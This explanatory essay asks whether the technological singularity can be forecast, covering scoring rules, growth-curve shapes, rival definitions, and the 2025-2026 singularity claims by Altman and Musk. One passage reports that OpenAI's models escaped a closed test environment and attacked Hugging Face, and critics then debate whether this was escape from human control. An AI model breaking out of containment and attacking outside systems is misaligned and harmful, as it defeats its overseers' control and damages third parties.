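# Whether the Singularity, as a Bend in an Exponential Curve, Can Be Forecast

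## What a forecast requires, and the growth curves behind the word "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, particularly artificial intelligence, changes human life so quickly and deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to what comes next. Writers disagree about most other aspects of it, including whether it is a moment, a period or a process. The best-known predicted date is 2045, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

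The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value, such as when dividing by zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Perhaps because of this origin, people tend to picture the technological singularity on a graph, where progress stays nearly flat for a long time, then bends upward and leaves the top of the page. "The singularity by 2045" then sounds like a forecast of when the bend will come.

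That forecast can be right or wrong only if someone in 2045 can tell whether the singularity has happened, which nobody could do at present.

### What a forecaster has to specify

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. According to its *FAQ*, a good question is one where a community of readers could agree, before and after the event, whether an outcome satisfies the terms. One of its examples is "Will Brent Crude Oil top $140/barrel before May 2022?" This question has a quantity (the price of one grade of oil), a threshold ($140) and a deadline. It also has a data source, since oil markets publish their prices, and someone with the authority to declare the answer, in this case the platform's staff. If a forecast lacks any of these five things, people can argue indefinitely about whether it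 came true.

The same page gives "When will the United States collapse?" as a poor question and suggests asking instead about the country's score in the Freedom in the World Report for 2050. The substitute is much clearer, but it is a different question, because a country could collapse in ways that a freedom score doesn't measure, or lose points without collapsing. Turning "the singularity" into a scorable question involves the same tradeoff between clarity and keeping the original meaning.

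A forecast needs a clear deadline. "By 2045" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Metaculus now prefers "before" to "by" for this reason, and defines "before 2045" as earlier than midnight UTC at the start of January 1, 2045. Kurzweil writes "around 2045" in one place and "by 2045" in another. If two readers disagree about whether 2049 would count as a hit, they have different forecasts in mind.

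Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on a quantity and a threshold, as the research group AI Impacts showed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his calculation. He puts the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will roughly match the capacity of all humanity. He does not call that the singularity. He reserves the term for the mid-2040s, when he projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and each year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all of today's human intelligence, a change he considers profound enough. AI Impacts objected that the argument includes no reason for an event to occur at a billion, or for the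 machines of the early 2030s not to cause a disruption of their own, so the threshold seems largely arbitrary.

Kurzweil's description of 2045 also varies. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *The Future Brain*, he tied the year to a billionfold rise in the intelligence of the "human/machine civilization". In his 2024 book, people extend their minds "many millions-fold" by then. A billion is a thousand times a million, and the first figure applies to a civilization's intelligence while the second applies to people's minds. Nobody has a unit for the intelligence of a civilization, though economists could at least estimate a year's output of computing hardware.

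The 2045 forecast specifies neither a data source nor a judge. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both claimed that the singularity had already arrived. If people came to accept such a claim, we could not tell whether Kurzweil's forecast had succeeded or missed by nineteen years, because it has no written rules for deciding.

Kurzweil himself has shown how to repair a claim of this kind. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text and people try to tell it from a human. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, never specified how to administer it. So when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against the prediction, he and Kurzweil agreed on rules, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), and the Long Now Foundation agreed to administer the bet. Other people have already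 declared the test passed. Kurzweil stands to gain if a machine passes, but he was able to dismiss those declarations as "premature announcements" because the written rules set a stricter standard.

### Scoring

The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

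One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because the forecaster may have been lucky. Metaculus treats scores as a measure of skill only when they accumulate over many questions and a long period. If a question's terms turn out to be too vague to apply, it can resolve as "Ambiguous", which leaves no 1 or 0 to put into the formula. As things stand, a question about "the singularity by 2045" would most likely resolve this way.

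### Five growth curves

Much of the argument for a date depends on the shape of a curve, and writers often use "exponential" for any curve that rises fast. The table gives simple examples of five shapes that recur in this literature. Each starts at 1, and *t* counts time steps, which could be years or decades.

| Curve | Formula | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
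| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Doubly exponential | 2^(2^t − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 5 / (5 − t) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |
| Logistic | 9 / (1 + 8 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.2 |

Even linear growth, which adds the same amount at every step, can produce a dramatic event. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in which machine intelligence rises steadily from a very low level while human intelligence stays constant. The machines pass through the rather narrow human range and keep improving. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences below it, so they experience the crossing as a sudden jump even though the growth is still linear.

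A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor at every step, so its doubling time is constant. A sum that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years, whether it starts at a hundred dollars or a hundred billion. With starting value x₀ and doubling time d, the formula is x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d).

When the percentage rate of growth rises without limit, the growth is super-exponential. One case is the doubly exponential curve, whose growth rate is itself an exponential, so the rate doubles at each step in the table. Kurzweil's model, as Sandberg sets it out, has this form. Knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, while the resources available for computation grow exponentially. The values become enormous but remain finite at every date.

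Hyperbolic growth is also super-exponential, and it is the only one of the five curves with a singularity in the mathematical sense. Its simplest formula is C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T a date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the value grows without limit. The date T is called a finite-time singularity. In the table, the first doubling takes 2.5 steps, the next 1.25 and the next 0.625, and infinitely many doublings occur before t = 5. Up to t = 3 the hyperbola lies below the straight line, and at t = 4 the two are equal, so a person with data from only the first few steps might well rank it as the slowest process of the five.

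A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, which is 9 in the table. Sandberg gives it as dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling and r sets the speed, and suggests it might apply to knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts. As fewer facts remain, the next one becomes harder to find. The absolute gain per unit of time peaks at the inflexion point, which is halfway to the ceiling, at 4.5 in this example.

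### The log plot, and what the choice of curve does to a date

On a log plot, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary graph. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth gradually flattens, both super-exponential curves bend upward (the hyperbola becomes vertical at T), and a logistic runs nearly straight before it levels off.

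Kurzweil opens his 2024 book with a log plot of the computing power that a constant dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023, and the line is roughly straight. He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. This agrees with his figure that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, since that increase is about thirteen and a half doublings, which would take about eighteen years at that rate. A page later he writes that in the early 2020s the world entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", but a straight line on a log plot has no steeper part.

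The choice of curve changes the predicted date by many years. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ computations per second between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. This billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five or six months. At a steady sixteen months per doubling, it would take forty years and end in the early 2070s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter, as in the doubly exponential row of the table. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's threshold and his figure for the early 2030s, but extends the straight line of his plot, should put the event a quarter of a century later.

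Only a hyperbola's formula gives a date at which growth becomes infinite. A forecaster who uses an exponential or doubly exponential curve has to choose a threshold separately, and the forecast date is when the curve crosses it. Kurzweil denies that rates of change will become infinite, and calls "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a change. Sandberg found few if any writers who think infinite progress is plausible, and he regrets that the name has led some critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He argues that when a growth model reaches a mathematical singularity, the model has probably stopped applying and some factor outside it takes over.

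### Where the word came from

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The sentence is Ulam's summary, not a quotation from von Neumann, and it mentions neither a date nor intelligent machines.

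The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast had a deadline and an approximate probability, and it failed. Any probability above 50% gets a Brier score worse than 0.25 when the event doesn't happen. Good's definition is loose, but that matters mainly in close cases, and the machines of 2000 were so far from meeting it that nobody needed a panel of judges.

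Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to Good's idea. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own work, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt in print. His influential statement came ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the event and expected it within thirty years. Vinge admitted that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty years. Because the deadline in such a promise moves each time someone repeats it, he gave dates, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He also described what people should see if he was wrong: hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, followed by a golden age that was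 also an end of progress. This is unusually careful for the genre, though "surprised" is not a probability and the period he gave has not yet ended.

Kurzweil's 2005 definition is broader. *Year 145* (MIT Libraries, 2011) quotes it as "a future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. A period has a beginning and an end, so a single date doesn't fully specify it. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil instead calls the Singularity an "event", the merging of human minds with AI. Sandberg's survey of the literature lists nine meanings of the term and mentions critics who would rather drop it.

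### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether the singularity "can be forecast" are usually about one of three things. The first is whether the claim is definite enough that two people using the same words would agree on what outcome would settle it. "A profound transformation of human capability by 2045" fails this test regardless of the evidence.

A claim can have a definite meaning even if nobody could observe whether it is true. One of Vinge's routes to the singularity is the development of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. There may well be a fact about whether a machine is awake, but there is no agreed way to detect it, so a forecast that depended on it would have no data. Infinite growth has a similar problem, because no statistical office will ever record an infinite value.

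A question can have a clear meaning and an answer everyone can check, yet still be impossible to predict better than chance. A coin toss is one example, since no forecaster improves on 50%. For technology, the fair comparison is usually a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend, rather than chance. A forecaster has to beat that rule repeatedly to show skill, and a single event in 2045 offers only one attempt. The evidence would have to come from shorter-term questions about the same quantity, such as the price of computing in each year before then.

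## Choosing which meaning of "singularity" is being forecast

Anyone scoring the forecast "the singularity by 2045" first has to ask what the speaker means by "singularity". Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. The table pairs each with the kind of question a forecaster could write about it.

| Meaning | What happens | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Accelerating progress |
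| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Accelerating progress |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | General AI, then accelerating progress |
| Superintelligence | An intelligence greater than any human's comes into existence | General AI |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows any useful forecast | Social disruption |
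| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for example when artificial intelligences succeed humanity | Social disruption |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until there is a crisis | Social disruption or stagnation |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows a logistic curve and begins to slow | Stagnation |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Accelerating progress |

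Some of the nine meanings are a poor fit for the four questions in the right-hand column, which are the ones forecasters usually face. Superintelligence is a higher bar than general AI, which is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forecasters tend to ask about general AI instead because they can compare a machine with people, whereas nobody has a scale for minds far above the human range. An intelligence explosion needs two questions, one about the date a machine that is good at designing machines arrives and one about the date of the speed-up that should follow. Infinite progress has to become a question about some large but finite rate.

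Sandberg names three major groupings, which are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Stagnation is not among them, but a forecaster can't leave it out, because it reverses the prediction. Two people might both write "the singularity will happen around 2045", one meaning accelerating change and the other an inflexion point. The first expects progress to keep speeding up after that date and the second expects it to slow down, so if growth slowed in the 2050s, only the second would have been right.

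Other pairs of meanings conflict too. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 argument that many definitions of the singularity are incompatible. Kurzweil extends his trend lines past the arrival of self-improving AI, whereas I. J. Good expected a sudden upswing at that point and Vinge expected prediction to fail there. If the old trend continues smoothly, there is no upswing, and if people can still predict the future from a graph, prediction has not failed. According to Sandberg, even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings at once.

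Choosing one of the nine meanings doesn't settle the singularity's scale or speed. Sandberg points out that a singularity might be local, confined to one system or a small group, or it might involve the whole economy. It might also happen at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. One company's AI system could improve enormously in a week while world output hardly changed.

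### Whether three shared features make one concept

Eden (2016) thinks the word is less ambiguous than this. *The Singularity Controversy*, his report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, claims that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. By superintelligence he means minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores are no longer a meaningful measure of them. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, and discontinuity is a turning point in history that people cannot see past. In a 2013 book, Eden and his co-authors had listed only acceleration and discontinuity, because they took superintelligence to be implied.

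Even if Eden is right, a forecaster who checks for his three features still has to choose a meaning, because each feature covers several different things. Eden includes intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, total output of goods and services, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of a system under acceleration. Two forecasters following his definition could reach opposite verdicts on the same year if one tracked the price of computing and the other tracked economic output. A discontinuity can take a few hours or several decades, but a change spread over decades is hard to distinguish from fast continuous growth, which a discontinuity ought to exclude. And if the sign of superintelligence is that the usual tests no longer work, no score on those tests could establish that it had arrived.

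The features also don't always occur together. Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because the next step in cosmic evolution need not matter more than earlier ones. Sandberg describes a linear takeover by machines, which involves no acceleration. The inflexion-point meaning doesn't require superintelligence. Eden could answer that Chaisson is a critic and that the other two are not careful accounts of a singularity, but then the agreement he found would depend partly on whom he counted as careful.

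Eden then divides the concept into "two distinct and very different scenarios". In one, people build superintelligent machines, which may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology and overcome disease and ageing. He blames confusion between the two for much of the quarrel over the singularity. So a forecaster who adopts all three features still has to ask which scenario the speaker means.

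Eden's definition has an advantage over the bare word because it requires three features, so a critic can refute the claim by showing that any one is missing. Requiring all three also makes a singularity much less likely than requiring any one. If a forecaster gives 60% to superintelligence by some date, 50% to acceleration and 40% to discontinuity, and treats the three as independent, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), or 88%. The features probably occur together, which would bring the two figures closer, but the chance of all three could never exceed 40% and the chance of at least one could never fall below 60%. A forecaster with settled opinions about the future could therefore report very different probabilities for "the singularity", depending on what the word requires.

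### One invented history, several verdicts

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a 70% probability to "the singularity will happen before 2045" without defining "singularity". Other people write proper rules for three of the word's four meanings, but nobody writes any for social disruption.

| Meaning | What happens in the invented history | Date | "Before 2045" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | An AI system passes a test of office and research work that a panel set in advance | 2036 | Right |
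| Accelerating progress | Growth in world output peaks at 6% a year in 2043, short of the 10% the rules require | Never | Wrong |
| Stagnation | The yearly gain in an index of technology is largest in 2047 and shrinks afterwards | 2047 | Wrong |
| Social disruption | Half of all clerical jobs disappear between 2038 and 2055, while families, schools and elections go on much as before | No agreed date | Undecidable |

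Everyone in this history agrees on every figure in the table, but they still can't agree on whether the forecast was right. The forecaster can announce success in 2036 and a critic can announce failure on the first day of 2045, and both are correct because they are answering different questions. The forecast's Brier score is 0.09 if "singularity" meant general AI, and 0.49 if it meant accelerating progress or stagnation. If it meant social disruption, the forecast has no score.

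Another difficulty with the stagnation question is that nobody could know on the first day of 2045 whether the largest yearly gain had already come, since a peak is visible only once later years have fallen short of it. The judge would have to wait several years to close the question. The forecaster has no reason to wait, and would choose general AI if free to pick a meaning after the fact.

### The claims of 2025 and 2026

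A real case of this confusion began in June 2025, when Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He didn't define the singularity, but he wrote that it "happens bit by bit" and that technological progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. AI tools already help researchers build better AI, and he called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while granting that it isn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without help. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also described superintelligence as close, which implies that it had not yet arrived.

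Of Sandberg's nine meanings, Altman's essay fits accelerating change best. It also fits self-improving technology if the larval version of self-improvement counts. It conflicts with Eden's definition because a smooth curve has no discontinuity. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and Eden uses the image for the limit of what people can foresee. Altman's words "event horizon" suggest a prediction horizon, yet he went on to predict that systems that can work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026 and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

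In January 2026, Elon Musk declared that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year (Electrek, 2026). He came closer than Altman to defining the term. In a podcast quoted by the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026), he described the singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". The claim that we have passed such a point is hard to test. A reversal would refute it, but no observation in a given year could confirm that a reversal will never come. It is also unclear what we cannot return from.

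His later remarks suggest that the meaning was not fixed. Two weeks after the podcast appearance, he told an audience at Davos that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as that year, so he still placed that event in the future (Umeh, 2026, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*). At the end of January he called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). These remarks are consistent if the singularity is a long process that begins before machines overtake people, but not if it is the overtaking itself. According to Electrek, Musk had also predicted in 2024 that general AI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't.

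Altman returned to the subject in an interview that the *Relentless* podcast released on July 25, 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about this and other advances.

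Neither man's reported remarks in July included a definition, so journalists supplied their own. Zahn (2026), in the ABC News article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, explained the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The day before, ABC News (2026) had titled a video of the same remark *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence*, which is a different event. In June, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, had reported that Altman expected machines to overtake people by the end of the decade. If Altman meant in July that AI had surpassed human intelligence, he announced the event five weeks after forecasting it, but if he meant that AI could improve itself, his forecast for 2030 was unaffected.

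### How the critics tested the claims

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complained that as far as he knew, none of the people making these claims had defined "singularity". He then went through the definitions he could find and rejected all of them.

Marcus first considered an age of abundance and said that we plainly don't live in one. He then argued that technological growth is not beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off. He didn't count the Hugging Face attack as a counterexample, because a person at OpenAI started the test and the company's ordinary safeguards were not in place. Kurzweil's merger of humans with AI through brain-computer interfaces hasn't happened. Marcus also thought we can still see ahead, though he offered little more than an approving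 reference to someone else's post. To judge whether Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. A system as good as the best humans should be able to do all ten, but by his count current AI could do no more than two.

The list of ten tasks is Marcus's best evidence, since he and an opponent agreed on it long before Altman's remark and he couldn't have shaped it to fit. But Marcus did the counting, and he has a stake in the answer. His point about companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired is weaker, because none of the definitions he discusses involves employment.

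Testing a claim against several definitions is sensible when the speaker won't provide one. If the claim fails on every reasonable definition, nobody has to settle which was intended. But Marcus left out the definition that suits Altman best, plain accelerating change. Altman could well be right under that definition, but his announcement would be uninteresting, because if the singularity is a stretch of one smooth exponential curve, people in 1990 were in it too and July 2026 was not special.

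Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, insisted by contrast that the term "has a precise meaning", which they attributed to Vinge. Under this definition, machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They argued that today's systems do neither. A model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and people must start a new round of training to make it smarter.

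Their definition is narrower than Vinge's, which allowed for superhuman intelligence through close links between people and computers or through biology. They also make "exceeds human intelligence" one of their two conditions, but then argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale and that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, Altman's claim can't be judged true or false on that condition. Their self-improvement condition is much more useful, because outsiders could in principle check whether people still start and direct each round of training.

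Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used a different test. He counted escape from human control as part of the singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". Like Riemer and Peter, he thought the singularity had not arrived, but an AI system could meet his conditions without ever improving itself.

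### Whether a vague word can name something real

A defender of the word can reply that this standard is too strict. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began and which changes belong to it, but they don't conclude that it didn't happen. On this view, "singularity" names a cluster of changes that cause one another. Machines that match people speed up research, which speeds up growth, and fast growth upsets societies. The futurist John Smart includes this idea in a definition that Danaylov quotes. Smart expects technology to become autonomous in its own development, to surpass humans in mental complexity, or to improve itself almost instantly, and says that if only one of these happens at first, the rest will soon follow.

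This is a fair point about language, so discarding the word altogether, as some critics want, would be an overreaction. But the point is less useful for forecasting. Historians named the Industrial Revolution afterwards, when they could see which changes had happened together. Whether the parts of the singularity will happen together is still disputed, and Sandberg considers it likely but not necessary. Stagnation can't belong to the cluster, at least not in the same years as acceleration.

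The claim that the changes form a cluster can be turned into a forecast, though, such as "If an AI system passes this test of general AI, world output will grow by more than 10% in at least one of the following ten years." In the invented history, a system passes in 2036 and growth never exceeds 6%, so the forecast turns out false at the end of 2046. If no system ever passes, the question closes without a score. Another method is to list several changes in advance and require a minimum number of them, as doctors do when they diagnose a condition from a list of symptoms. With either method, the question's title can still use the vague word "singularity", as long as the rules for resolving the question don't depend on it.

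### Holding a forecast to one meaning

When someone claims that the singularity will happen by a certain year, the forecaster must first ask what they mean by "singularity". If they mean several things, the forecaster must specify whether all of them have to happen or at least one, and estimate the probability of that outcome.

The speaker should then say what observation by the deadline would make them admit they were wrong. Altman's gradual singularity is hard to test this way because he writes that wonders become routine and then "table stakes", so both a dramatic new capability and public indifference to it support his view. To make the claim testable, he would have to name a capability that should exist by some date, or a minimum rate of progress.

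Once chosen, the meaning has to stay the same. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) describes an exchange in which it could easily have changed. On November 22, 2026, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and again welcomed people to the singularity, two days after an Anthropic researcher said that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, objected that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions. Musk's post gave no criterion, so a defender could answer that Musk meant only superintelligence in mathematics. That narrower claim might be a good one, but LeCun's objection would have succeeded against the original.

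People should be free to change their minds about what matters. They can let the old forecast be scored, or record it as unscorable, and then enter the new one with its own date and probability. If a speaker changes the meaning after every objection and won't accept a score on any version, the forecaster should reject the forecast rather than give it a low probability. Even 1% is a claim about a definite event, and the speaker hasn't described one.

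## Finding where a growth curve can bend

An exponential curve has no bend for a forecaster to date, but many people would point to one if asked to pick a single meaning of "singularity." Kurzweil calls this bend the knee of the curve.

### Why an exponential has no special point

The exponential curve from the earlier table of growth curves ran 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. If you cross out the first two values and divide the rest by four, you get 1, 2, 4, 8, which is how the row began. The same thing happens wherever you start. For x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time, the value s years later is

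x(t + s) = x₀ × 2^((t + s)/d) = 2^(s/d) × x(t)

The factor 2^(s/d) depends on how long you wait but not on when you start, so moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same constant. You could lay the stretch from 1900 to 1950 exactly over the stretch from 2000 to 2050 by relabelling the vertical axis. If the shape of the curve made 1930 special, it would make every other year special in the same way.

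The yearly gain doesn't help locate a bend either. An exponential quantity grows by a fixed share of its size each year, so its yearly gain is also exponential, with the same doubling time, and never peaks or changes direction.

Among smooth growth curves, only exponentials have this property. If you cross out the first two values of the linear row and divide the rest by three, you get 1, 1.33, 1.67, which rises more slowly than the original. So a growth curve whose shape singles out a date can't be a pure exponential.

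### Why people see a knee anyway

*The Inflection Point of the Exponential Function* (Pu, 2024) plots eˣ over three ranges of the horizontal axis. The curve seems to take off at about 3.5 when the axis runs from 0 to 5, at about 8 when it runs from 0 to 10, and at about 1 when it runs from 0 to 2.

One way to keep the idea of a knee is to define it as the point where the plotted line curves most sharply. Curvature is y″/(1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For an exponential y = A·exp(kt) with growth rate k, y″ is k times y′, so the curvature at slope m is km/(1 + m²)^(3/2). This is largest when 1 + m² = 3m², which gives m = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Every growing exponential has exactly one such point, where the line climbs at about 35 degrees.

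This is consistent with the earlier proof, because a line's angle on a graph depends on how much height stands for a dollar and how much width stands for a year. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion in 2026 and always grows at 3% a year. If a trillion dollars takes up as much length as one year, the sharpest curvature comes in about 2018. If a billion dollars takes up that length instead, the economy is the same but every point on the graph is a thousand times higher, and the sharpest curvature moves back by ln(1000)/0.03, or about 230 years, to around 1788. If a quadrillion dollars takes up that length, it comes around 2248.

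Engineers who look for knees know about this problem. By "knee" they usually mean the place where a rising curve levels off, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil means. An example is the point where adding more machines to a computer system stops improving its performance much. Fok and Ye (2024), in *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data*, define the knee on normalised data instead of the original scale. Kneedle, a widely used method, also begins by rescaling the data to fit a 1-by-1 square, according to the *Kneedle* page of knarrow's software documentation. It then finds the points that rise furthest above the diagonal.

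Rescaling to a square removes the units. For a curve that bends upward, the method would pick the point furthest below the diagonal. On Pu's three graphs this gives 1.2, 3.4 and 7.7, close to the 1, 3.5 and 8 that he judged by eye, so the rule seems to match what people see.

But the answer still depends on where the graph starts and ends. When a graph covers a period T much longer than the doubling time, the knee falls about ln(kT)/k years before the right-hand edge. The next table applies this formula to the computing power a dollar buys, assuming it has doubled every sixteen months since 1939 and will continue to.

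| Graph runs from 1939 to | Knee appears in about |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1998 |
| 2023 | 2016 |
| 2045 | 2037 |

On all three graphs, the knee appears seven or eight years before the end. A forecaster who predicts a knee before 2045 will be right on any graph that ends in 2045, and could have been right about 2005 in the same way by using a graph that ended in 2005.

### The exchange between Kurzweil and Kelly

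In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth begins almost unnoticeably and turns explosive beyond the knee. He gave a talk about the book at Microsoft that year and, according to the blog post *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), said that people often don't see exponential growth until a "knee point". The blogger added that exponential growth can make people doubt that it exists, and illustrated this by redrawing the same data over a shorter period. Kurzweil's remark in the talk is about when people notice growth, which is easier to defend than a claim about the curve itself.

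The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the stronger claim in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). He argued that the line on an ordinary graph of exponential growth looks nearly vertical at whatever date the graph ends, so the singularity always seems about to happen, as it would have to Benjamin Franklin in 1800. Kelly later added a set of graphs by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve looks vertical thirty years from now. Each time Winston extended the graph by ten years, the part that had looked vertical now looked flat, and a new vertical stretch appeared at the edge. The same effect makes Altman's "one smooth curve" look vertical to anyone looking forward.

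Part of Kelly's essay makes a weaker argument. One of Kurzweil's charts plots major events in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes, and the points fall along a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, where it seemed to show a singularity happening now. Kelly took this as further evidence that exponential growth always appears to be reaching its climax. But exponential growth forms a straight line only when the time axis is linear. On a logarithmic count of years before the present, the present lies infinitely far to the right, and events seem to pile up towards whatever date the chart counts back from.

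In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He would extend a straight line only on a plot with a linear time axis, and only after checking that the technologies behind the trend won't run into a limit. He was right about that chart, but Kelly's argument against the knee is about ordinary graphs and doesn't depend on it, so Kurzweil's objection doesn't refute that argument.

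Kurzweil agreed with Kelly on the main point, writing that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He argued that smooth growth can still transform society once it reaches a high enough level. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two periods look identical on a log plot, but the second changed far more people's lives.

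### What the reply saves and what it gives up

Kurzweil's reply preserves the idea that some dates on a smooth curve matter more than others. Kelly showed that the shape of an exponential can't single out a date, but his conclusion that the singularity is meaningless goes too far, because something outside the curve still can. Pu recalls a school puzzle about bacteria that double every day, filling half a dish on day 29 and all of it on day 30. The bacteria grow at the same rate throughout, but day 30 is special because of the size of the dish.

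But this reply concedes that the curve has no bend. If growth is exponential, its percentage rate is the same at the chosen date as at any other, so studying the graph won't reveal when society will change. Kurzweil has not always been consistent about this, since his 2024 book refers to a "sharply steepening part" of the curve. He could correctly answer that the yearly gains are larger than before, but that is true every year under exponential growth.

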